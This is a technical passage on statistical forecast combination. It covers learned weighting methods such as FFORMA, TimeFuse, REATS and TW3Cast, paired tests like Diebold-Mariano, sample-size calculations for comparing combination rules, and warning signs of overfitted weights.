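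The method first computes features for stretches of past data whose next values are already known. In the Toto version, these features include statistical moments (such as the average and the spread), autocorrelation (how closely each value follows earlier ones), seasonality, the sampling frequency and the forecast horizon.

Next, every model forecasts every stretch, and the system scores each forecast against a naive method that repeats the values from one season earlier:

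$$E_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{MASE}_i}{\text{MASE}_{\text{naive}}} + \frac{\text{CRPS}_i}{\text{CRPS}_{\text{naive}}}\right).$$

MASE is a scaled absolute error of the central forecast, and CRPS scores the whole range of outcomes the model predicts. An $E_i$ of 0.8 means the model's error was 20% lower than the naive method's.

A learning algorithm called XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, then turns the features x into a number $z_i$ for each model. A softmax converts these numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

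$$w_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{e^{z_1(x)} + \dots + e^{z_N(x)}}.$$

If the trees give A, B and C the values 1, 0.5 and −0.5 for a storm at sea, the weights are 55%, 33% and 12%. Forecasts of 90, 100 and 120 knots then combine to give 97.0 knots. For a storm near land, the values might be −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the same three forecasts would give 109.7 knots.

In FFORMA, training adjusts the trees to lower the weighted average of the models' errors, $\sum_i w_i E_i$. Raising $z_i$ slightly changes this average at the rate

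$$w_i\,(E_i - \bar{E}),$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the current weighted average. If the three errors at sea were 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, then $\bar{E}$ is 0.89 and the rates are −0.051, 0.002 and 0.050. Training therefore raises A's value, lowers C's and leaves B's almost unchanged. Repeating this over thousands of cases gives trees that favour A for cases that resemble the ones where A did well.

A weakness of this training target is that it measures the average of the models' errors, not the error of their average. Suppose two models have independent errors and MSEs of 1.0 and 1.1. The weighted average of their MSEs is lowest, at 1.0, when the first model gets all the weight, yet the simple average of their forecasts has an MSE of 0.525. Limits on the number and depth of the trees usually keep the weights from becoming this extreme, but the target still doesn't account for errors that cancel.

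The Toto ensemble ranked first on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, when Khwaja and colleagues published it in June 2026. They did not compare it with an equal average of the same ten models, so the ranking does not show how much the learned weights added. On average, the five Toto models together got 39% of the weight, Chronos-2 got 32% and the other four models got 29%. Equal weights would have given the Toto models 50% and Chronos-2 10%. Khwaja and colleagues nevertheless present the learned weights as evidence of Toto's strength, because its family got the largest share.

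The study by Wang, Kang and colleagues described in the previous section compared feature-based weights with equal weights on the M4 series, FFORMA's original setting. The feature-based weights gave an error 13% lower than the simple average's, though dropping the weak methods did almost as well.

### Testing whether relative accuracy is predictable

Before training anything, a user can test whether features predict which of two forecasts will be better. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, start from the difference in loss between the two, which for squared error is

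$$d_{t+1} = e_{1,t+1}^2 - e_{2,t+1}^2.$$

A conventional test checks whether this difference is zero on average. Giacomini and White test whether it is zero on average given what the forecaster knew at time t. The user picks a few features $h_t$, normally including a constant, and multiplies each by the loss difference that followed. If nothing in $h_t$ predicts relative accuracy, each product should average about zero. For forecasts one step ahead, the test statistic is the number of cases times the uncentred R² from regressing the number 1 on the products. With two features, a value above 5.99 rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level.

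If the test rejects, the decision rule is to regress $d_{t+1}$ on $h_t$ and use the fitted equation to predict the next difference. A positive prediction means that the first forecast will probably have the larger loss, so the user switches to the second. Suppose the fitted equation for models A and B is

$$\text{predicted difference} = -60 + 6 \times \text{wind shear in knots},$$

where wind shear is the change in wind with height, which can disrupt a storm. At a shear of 5 knots the prediction is −30 and the user picks A. At 20 knots it is +60 and the user picks B. This is still a thresholded rule, but the threshold of 10 knots is where the two models' predicted losses are equal.

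The test can reject even when switching is not worthwhile. If A's expected squared error were 60 lower than B's on every storm, the test would reject given enough data, and the rule would pick A every time.

Zhu and Timmermann (2022), in *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, show when switching between forecasts, which they call rotation, lowers the expected loss. Whether it does depends on the strength of the features used to monitor the forecasts and on the accuracy of the predictors inside the forecasting models. They also derive bounds that allow for estimation error.

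The predicted difference has to change sign fairly often for rotation to help much. If the predictions are correct on average and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the gain from rotation depends on how far ahead the better model is overall.

| Better model's average advantage | How often rotation picks the other model | Reduction in MSE compared with the better model alone |
|---|---|---|
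| 0 | 50% | 0.40s |
| 0.5s | 31% | 0.20s |
| s | 16% | 0.08s |
| 2s | 2% | 0.01s |

Even if rotation beats the better model, it may not beat the simple average, which often beats the better model too. If two models each have an MSE of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the simple average lowers the MSE by 0.25. To match that, rotation needs an s of about 0.63, so the models' expected squared errors must typically differ by more than half of their average size, in a direction the features can predict. At a correlation of 0.9, the required s is only 0.13. Rotation is therefore more promising when averaging reduces the error only slightly, although models that make nearly the same errors also have smaller differences in accuracy to predict.

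The user can include the simple average among the options and run the test on the difference in loss between the average and a single model. The result shows directly whether there are recognisable cases in which to use the single model instead of the average.

### TimeFuse: small gains over a good average

*Breaking Silos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TimeFuse, which avoids the weakness in FFORMA's target by training on the error of the combined forecast. TimeFuse computes 24 features of the input series, multiplies them by one layer of learned coefficients and applies a softmax to get weights for 13 neural-network forecasters. It trains with the Huber loss, which grows like the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that one model's wild forecasts do not dominate. The training cases come from validation data, because an overfitted model would look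 more accurate than it is on its own training data and would get too much weight.

Liu and colleagues compared TimeFuse with equal averages of the k models that did best on validation data, for different values of k. TimeFuse beat every such average on all seven long-horizon datasets, which include electricity use, road traffic and weather. They show those results only in a chart, but in a separate test they give numbers for the average of a subset of models picked on validation data.

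| Datasets | Measure | TimeFuse | Average of selected models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven long-horizon | MSE | 0.257 | 0.263 | −2.3% |
| Four road traffic | Mean absolute error | 21.60 | 22.29 | −3.1% |
| Five electricity price | MSE | 0.301 | 0.312 | −3.5% |

So a well-chosen equal average gave most of the benefit. But choosing it took some work, because the best number of models to average was ten on one dataset and two on another.

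The features seem to carry information. Removing any one of the four groups of features (statistical, temporal, spectral and those on relationships between variables) raised the mean absolute error by about 2% on the long-horizon datasets, nearly as much as TimeFuse's lead over the selected average. A larger set of 165 features did no better than the 24. The learned weights also transferred fairly well. When Liu and colleagues left a dataset out of training and then tested TimeFuse on it, the MSE was at most 1.6% higher than with normal training, and still below the best single model's on six of the seven datasets.

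### REATS: larger gains, mostly from fixing bad weights

*REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to set the weights. The prompt describes the series in words and numbers, describes the four candidate forecasting models, and gives the weights that would have worked best on three similar past series. The language model writes out its reasoning, then gives a percentage weight for each candidate.

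Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers use the known outcome of each training series to find the non-negative weights that minimise the MSE, and the language model learns to imitate them. In the second, the model proposes weights and is rewarded mostly according to $1/(1 + 20\delta)$, where $\delta$ is how far the MSE of its combination exceeds the lowest possible one. This term is 1 when $\delta$ is 0 and 0.5 when $\delta$ is 0.05. Because it stays between 0 and 1, one very bad proposal can't outweigh the differences among good ones.

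The researchers tested the system on eight datasets with two pools of four models. The fixed weights in the table minimise the MSE on past data and stay the same for every test case in a dataset.

| Method | MSE, foundation models | MSE, smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.1902 | 0.3173 |
| Fixed weights from training data | 0.1606 | 0.1352 |
| Fixed weights from validation data | 0.1597 | 0.1516 |
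| Neural network setting weights by case | 0.1602 | 0.1771 |
| REATS | 0.1384 | 0.1080 |

With the foundation models, the MSE of REATS was 13.3% lower than with fixed weights from validation data and 27% lower than with equal weights. With the smaller models, it was 20.1% lower than with the better set of fixed weights and 66% lower than with equal weights.

Equal weights did badly in the second pool because one of the four models, TimeXer, had an average MSE of 1.67, about eight times that of the best model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, TimeXer was the strongest single model on most of the long-horizon datasets, so its poor results here probably come from the set-up. Any check on past data would have led a user to drop it. Fixed weights alone achieved 87% of REATS's improvement over the equal average in this pool, and 59% in the pool of foundation models.

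The 20.1% gain over fixed weights also comes mostly from the weather dataset, where the MSE fell from 0.207 to 0.021. That drop accounts for 86% of the total improvement. Over the other seven datasets, the average MSE was only 3.5% lower than with fixed weights, similar to TimeFuse's margin over a selected average. The result for foundation models is more convincing because REATS had the lowest error on all eight datasets.

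Setting weights case by case can do worse than using fixed weights. The neural network in the table also set weights this way, using the same forecasts and data splits, but it only tied with fixed weights in one pool and did 31% worse than the better fixed weights in the other.

### A frozen table and weights from recent performance

In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) take an intermediate route between fixed weights and a new decision for each case. They choose a forecasting method once for each of GIFT-Eval's 97 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon, using recent data held back from the training set, and record the choices in a fixed table. An entry can be a single model, an equal average of two to four models, or a "tournament" that compares six base models on the held-back data. The models include versions that Thierry and Rochet fine-tuned for particular datasets.

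To limit estimation error, the system weights the models in a blend equally and uses the data only to choose which models to include. If a blend of the two largest models comes within 5% of the tournament's winner, the system uses the blend, on the grounds that a narrow win is usually noise. It can still replace the default model for a single series, but only if that model did badly on the series' recent history and the challenger beat it by at least 10% on average and on both of the segments tested.

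On September 14, 2026, the system's mean rank on MASE was 19.4, the third best of 130 entries, while its best base model had a mean rank of 33.8. Thierry and Rochet did not include an equal average of all the base models, and some of the improvement comes from fine-tuning. Ranks on a crowded leaderboard also exaggerate small differences. Using the tournament for every task gave a mean rank of 38.0, but on the tasks where the final system used a specialist or a blend instead, the median reduction in error was only 2.0%.

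The top entry in that ranking, with a mean rank of 14.9, uses Synapse, a method by Das and colleagues. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* that Synapse weights each model by its performance on the recent history of the series and builds the combined forecast by sampling from the models' predicted ranges. The entry also includes a forecasting model trained with the help of a language model's reasoning, and Thierry and Rochet's comparison has no equally weighted average of the same models, so the rank does not isolate the effect of the weights. The Toto ensemble, which ranked first in June, was not among the top eight.

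### Noisy weights and shifting data

Xie and colleagues warn that weights set case by case can become unstable when the signal used to set them is noisy or the data shift. The increase in error from noise follows from the formula for a wrong weight given earlier. Suppose two models are equally accurate, with independent errors and an MSE of 1 each, and no feature can predict which will be more accurate on a given case. The best weight is then one half on every case, which gives an MSE of 0.50. If a learned weight varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.2, the MSE rises to 0.58. As with estimated weights, shrinkage towards equal weights, or towards good fixed weights, reduces this increase.

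Shifts in the data make the forecasts less accurate because the system learned from past data how features relate to errors. Liu and colleagues found that some of their models did well on the validation data used to train the weights but behaved differently on the test data, and that removing such models sometimes improved the results. REATS had a similar problem when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the smaller models and then used it to weight four foundation models that were not in its training. Its average MSE was still 7.8% lower than with fixed weights, but its MSE on the road-traffic data was 67% higher.

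Xie and colleagues add that most systems rely on shallow signals, such as hand-crafted features or past validation scores. They also say that few researchers check whether the learned weights reflect real properties of the series or quirks of the benchmark.

### Why perfect choice is out of reach

Researchers often motivate these systems by showing that the most accurate model differs from case to case. Liu and colleagues report that none of 14 models was the most accurate on more than 23.2% of test cases, and that even the weakest came first on some. But chance alone would also spread first places across the models, since 14 equally good models would each come first about 7% of the time.

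Luck also makes a perfect choice look far better than any rule could be. Suppose two unbiased models have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1 on every case. Someone who could pick the closer forecast after seeing each outcome would have an MSE of

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.36,$$

compared with 0.50 for the simple average. No feature could achieve any of that apparent gain, because the models are equally reliable on every case. With perfect hindsight about the weights the MSE would be even lower, 0.18, since some weighted average is exactly right whenever the outcome lies between the two forecasts.

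A more realistic benchmark is to pick the best model for each dataset or task with hindsight, because this averages out much of the luck. Thierry and Rochet compared their system with a rule that picked the base model with the lowest test error on each of the 97 tasks. Their system beat this rule on 37 tasks, which was possible because it could also use blends and fine-tuned models, but it was more than 10% worse on 30. A sizeable gap remained even though the system made only one decision per task and could base it on hundreds of past windows.

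### Deciding when to choose again

Someone who has picked a model also has to decide when to reconsider. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, treats this as a comparison of costs. The user should search for a new model when

$$q K c_B > c_R,$$

where q is the probability that the current model is wrong in a way that matters, K is the number of future periods affected, $c_B$ is the loss avoided per period by changing it and $c_R$ is the cost of the change. With a 30% probability, 12 periods and an avoidable loss of 2 per period, a search is worthwhile if it costs less than 7.2.

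Katz tested several triggers for a new model search on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 competition, choosing among 12 forms of exponential smoothing. One was a tracking signal, which starts a search when the current model's recent errors are too biased in one direction. It was as accurate as searching at every review when forecasting three months ahead, but it was no more accurate at any horizon than a fixed schedule with the same number of searches (nine per series).

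Another trigger fired when a rival model scored sufficiently better on validation data. If the system then switched to the model with the best validation score, it did worse than a matched schedule at three months but better at long horizons. If it chose a model by AICc, a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, it beat the schedule at all five horizons tested. Switching to the model with the best validation score still gave the largest gains at long horizons.

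The gains were small. At 18 months, switching to the validation winner reduced the error by 0.4% compared with the matched schedule, a difference that was statistically clear only because there were so many series. The choice among the 12 forms had little average effect on accuracy, so even a well-timed switch could not reduce the error much.

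## Testing the three rules on the same forecasts

Most people who combine forecasts have far fewer cases than Katz did, and the differences between rules are often nearly as small as those Katz found. A fair test has to keep everything the same except the rule, and the user needs to know how small a difference the test can detect.

The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix the set of models, including their versions, prompts and number of runs, and save every forecast with its stated confidence.
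2. Split the cases by time, using older cases for validation and newer ones for the test. Keep related questions on the same side.
3. Choose everything adjustable on validation data alone: estimated weights, recalibration factors, damping and thresholds.
4. Freeze those choices.
5. Score every rule on the same test cases, along with the single model that did best on validation data.
6. For each test case, subtract one rule's loss from the other's, and check whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.

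If the split date is July 1, validation questions must have resolved by then, because nobody setting weights on that date could have used later outcomes. Test forecasts must all be made after July 1. With language models, the test questions should also resolve after every model's training data ends, or some models may have seen the answers, as probably happened with the older questions in Douven's study.

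Related questions often share an outcome, like the five questions from each market in *AIA Forecaster*. If related questions are split between the validation and test sets, the validation data contain answers to test questions. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues, in *Model averaging in ecology*, examined 180 studies of model averaging and found that most judged accuracy on separate test data. They point out that this approach depends critically on the test data being independent of the training data.

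*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* shows why the test should include the best individual forecast. The study compares equal weights, weights inverse to past MSE and the best individual estimate on the same held-out software projects. In three of four datasets, combining lowered the average error by about 1% to 9%, although the gains were statistically uncertain. In the fourth, a human's first estimate was far more accurate than those of the three models. Averaging it equally with theirs raised the error by 90%, and inverse-MSE weights raised it by 33%. Comparing only the two combinations would have shown that inverse-MSE weights were much more accurate than equal weights, but not that both were less accurate than the human.

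### Testing paired differences

Hard questions tend to be hard for every rule, so the rules' scores rise and fall together. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes much of this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing language models and gives the equivalent of

$$s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r s_A s_B,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, r is their correlation and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If both rules' Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the correlation is 0.875, $s_d$ is 0.10. A test that ignored the pairing would use 0.28 and need eight times as many questions.

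For forecasts made over time, the usual test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference in loss over n test cases, and a result outside ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. The loss can be squared error or, as in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a proper score for probability forecasts. Under a proper score, such as the Brier score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

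The test differs from an ordinary t-test in how it calculates $\hat{\sigma}^2$, which is the variance of the differences plus twice their covariances at nearby times. If one rule suits current conditions, it may win for months in a row, and those wins are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes such persistence as typical in macroeconomic studies.

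Suppose the average difference over 400 weekly forecasts is 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the weeks are independent, the statistic is 2.4 and the test rejects equal accuracy. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.3, $\hat{\sigma}^2$ rises from 0.010 to 0.016, the statistic falls to 1.9 and the test no longer rejects.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists the main assumptions: the differences must behave the same way throughout the test period, and their dependence must fade over time. The test can also be unreliable in short samples. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compare a survey's estimates of current-quarter US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. Three standard versions of the test rejected equal accuracy, but four versions designed to be more reliable in short samples did not. One of the four splits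 the 40 quarters into five blocks, takes the average difference in each and runs a t-test on the five averages. Its statistic of 2.15 was below the cut-off, which is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because there are only five averages. When the versions disagree, Shin and Schor recommend relying on the ones designed for short samples.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not the models behind them. The test therefore suits frozen combination rules, since the user only wants to know which set of forecasts is better.

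A block bootstrap does the same job by simulation. It draws blocks of consecutive test cases at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many cases as the original test, and then calculates the average difference. The middle 95% of the averages from 10,000 repetitions gives a 95% confidence interval. The blocks must be long enough to preserve the dependence between cases. Consecutive quarterly forecasts for four quarters ahead overlap by three quarters, so blocks should be at least four quarters long.

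For yes/no questions, the natural block is a group of related questions, such as all five from one market. Drawing the questions individually would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. On three language-model benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for groups made standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one ninth as many questions.

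### How many cases the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, a test needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{s_d}{\text{average difference}}\right)^2$$

independent cases. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. If the paired Brier differences have an average of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the ratio is 20 and the test needs about 3,100 cases. The table inverts the formula, with the same standard deviation.

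| Independent questions | Smallest Brier difference with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 |
| 300 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 3,100 | 0.005 |

With 300 questions, a true gain of 0.005 is smaller than its standard error, and the test would detect it only about 14% of the time. The measured gain must be at least 0.011 to be significant, so any significant gain would overstate the true one by a factor of more than two. Published gains of a few thousandths on a few hundred questions are therefore weak evidence for one rule over another, whether or not they are significant.

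Many published comparisons are this small or smaller. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that only 31 questions were used to produce a well-known result in which a combination of 12 language models rivalled a human crowd. With a standard deviation of 0.10, a test that size could reliably detect only differences of 0.05 or more. In a live test on 64 markets in *AIA Forecaster*, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the difference was not statistically significant.

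Weighting the questions unequally also reduces precision. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, the 243 market questions made up half of the score. If the differences vary as much among these as among the other questions, the 1,587 questions give only about as much information as 820 equally weighted ones. If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.10, the test could reliably detect a mean difference of about 0.010, which is also the gain they measured from averaging ten runs. Their bootstrap accounts for the weighting by resampling the two groups separately.

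The per-question standard deviation will not always be 0.10. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that for a given set of N independent questions, luck in the outcomes gives the average Brier difference a standard deviation of at most $\delta/\sqrt{N}$, where $\delta$ is the root-mean-square gap between the two forecasts. So 0.10 is a reasonable upper figure for forecasters who typically differ by 10 percentage points.

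Two combinations of the same forecasts are usually closer together than that, which makes the differences less noisy but also smaller. For two models, the gain from the best weights over equal weights equals $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is now the gap between the two combined forecasts. If B is their Brier score and the gap is unrelated to the size of the error, $s_d$ is about $2\delta\sqrt{B}$. Putting both into the sample-size formula gives

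$$n \approx \frac{31B}{\text{gain}}.$$

For the AIA Forecaster and the market, B is 0.106 and the estimated gain is 0.0013. Showing that the best weights beat equal ones would therefore take about 2,500 independent questions, but the test had 322 markets.

In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, the median of four models scored 0.215, the best single model 0.217 and the mean 0.219 (lower is better). Even if the per-question differences between the median and the mean had a standard deviation of only 0.05, detecting the 0.004 gap would take about 1,200 independent questions. The market scored 0.176, and confirming its lead would take far fewer.

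Testing the rules on numerical forecasts can take fewer cases if the models' reliability varies. In the earlier example, two models have independent errors whose variances swap between 1 and 4, and their stated standard deviations are correct. If the errors are normally distributed, the numbers of cases required are as follows.

| Comparison | Difference in MSE | Standard deviation | Cases needed |
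|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average and inverse-variance weights | 0.45 | 1.36 | 72 |
| Inverse-variance weights and switching | 0.20 | 0.85 | 141 |
| Simple average and switching | 0.25 | 2.03 | 518 |

The last comparison needs the most cases, even though the difference is not the smallest, because switching discards one forecast completely and its errors are often quite unlike those of the simple average.

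Comparing each pair of the three rules gives three chances of a false positive. The simplest fix is to name the main comparison in advance. The alternative is to divide the 5% significance level by three, which raises the number of cases needed in the first example from about 3,100 to about 4,200.

Two rules can differ in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference between them. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares ensembles of neural networks with the naive forecast that tomorrow's S&P 500 will equal today's. The naive forecast had the lower error over 966 trading days, but neither difference was significant (the Diebold-Mariano statistics were 1.35 and 1.15). The researchers sensibly attribute this to the test's low power rather than to equal accuracy. If the true difference were as large as the larger of the two observed,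 an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 4,200 trading days, or more than 16 years.

### A controlled test of tuning

*Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (Kumar, Mishra and Lone, 2026) includes a good example of a controlled comparison. Its systems classify whether the speaker in a short video interview is ambivalent or hesitant about changing a behaviour. The data consist of 778 training, 124 validation and 525 test videos, with no person in more than one set.

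Each member of the ensemble outputs a probability, and the system averages these and applies a cut-off to choose a label. A common rule is to search for the best weights and cut-off on the validation videos. Kumar and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules that keep the cut-off at 0.5. One weights all members equally, and the other weights them by average precision, a measure of how well a member ranks positive cases above negative ones. They tested all three rules on the same groups of four, five and six members.

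The weights found by search scored lowest for every group size. Their macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts both classes equally, was lower than that of the precision-based weights by 0.034 for four members, 0.033 for five and 0.005 for six. Equal weights always scored within 0.006 of the precision-based weights, as expected, because the latter were also nearly equal, ranging from 15.7% to 17.2%. The search put 71.7% of the weight on one weak member in the group of four and 56.1% in the group of six.

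Because the members stayed the same, the loss must come from the tuning. No recipe searched for only the weights or only the cut-off, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from each. The three results are not fully independent, because the groups share members and test videos. Kumar and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences. The smallest, 0.005, is well below the standard deviation of 0.015 that they found when they retrained the six-member ensemble with different random seeds, although that figure includes variation in the members, which are fixed in this comparison.

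Validation scores also predicted the best single member poorly. The member that ranked first of six on validation came fifth on the test, and the member that came first on the test had ranked fourth on validation.

The study used a classification task, in which the threshold turns an average probability into a label rather than switching between models. It therefore provides no direct evidence about thresholded rules for forecasts. But the danger of tuning on 124 cases should still apply, because a switching threshold also has to be set using past data.

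### How close published studies come to testing all three rules

Few studies compare simple, confidence-weighted and thresholded averaging on the same forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* compares the simple average with a thresholded rule, but does not weight the ten forecasts by confidence or report any tuning of the threshold. Tian and colleagues compare equally weighted and confidence-weighted votes, but do not test a rule that switches at a threshold.

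The study of brain-scan software mentioned in the first section perhaps has the closest design, but it always uses the most confident program instead of switching at a threshold. *Comparative Study of Decision-Level Fusion Strategies for Multi-Sensor CNN-Based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* also includes an average and a rule that follows the most confident model, but its models diagnose machine faults.

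Some research on human judgment comes close to this comparison. *Can Simple Transmission Chains Foster Collective Intelligence in Binary-Choice Tasks?* reanalyses two datasets to find out which ways of combining answers suit them. In one, 109 people judged which of two cities was larger, for 1,000 pairs, and in the other, 40 physicians judged whether 108 skin lesions were cancerous. Everyone also rated their confidence. For each case, the researchers estimated how often someone who was right reported more confidence than someone who was wrong. The same check is useful on validation data before testing confidence weights or a threshold, because neither can help much if confidence does not separate good forecasts from bad ones.

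*Collective wisdom* (Lyon, Wintle and Burgman, 2015) compared many ways of combining people's interval estimates of unknown quantities. Removing outliers and averaging the rest was the most accurate. This method uses a cut-off, but it drops estimates that are far from the others, whatever their stated confidence.

The missing comparison needs only arithmetic once a user has saved the forecasts and the stated confidence, because all three rules can be applied to the same table without running the models again. Collecting enough cases with known outcomes is harder.

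### Signs of failure

**The gain vanishes on test data.** The gain normally shrinks somewhat, because the weights were chosen partly using the validation data. For the earlier pair of models, with error standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, weights estimated from 22 past cases appear to lower the MSE on those cases by about 0.08 compared with equal weights. Half of that is the gain that perfect weights would give, and the other half comes from fitting noise. On new cases, estimation error cancels the real gain, so the estimated weights do no better than equal ones.

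If the best threshold is at the edge of the search range, the rule has probably turned into a simpler one, such as the simple average or always using the most confident model. The user should widen the range if possible, and adopt the simpler rule if the best threshold is still at the edge.

**The error jumps when the threshold moves slightly.** A small change in the threshold affects only a few cases, so a jump means that the result depends on those few. Suppose one model missed a storm's wind speed by 30 knots and the simple average missed by 10. Moving that storm across the threshold changes the MSE over 200 storms by 4. Plotting validation error against the threshold makes such jumps easy to see, and a broad, shallow minimum is more trustworthy than a narrow one. Even a stable threshold may not suit other tasks, because the best cut-offs varied widely across benchmarks in Yang and colleagues'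 voting experiments.

**The weights change sign between samples.** If the pair of models above had an error correlation of 0.9, the best weight on the weaker model would be −29%. With 30 past cases, the typical error in that estimate is 34 percentage points, so about one sample in five would give a positive weight. Refitting the weights on bootstrap samples of the validation data shows whether this is happening. If the signs keep changing, the data don't determine the weights precisely enough to leave them unrestricted, and it would be safer to forbid negative weights or shrink all the weights towards equal ones. Kumar and colleagues had a related problem with a seventh ensemble member. A rule fitted on the validation videos gave it a negative weight, although including it in the ensemble slightly improved average precision on the test.
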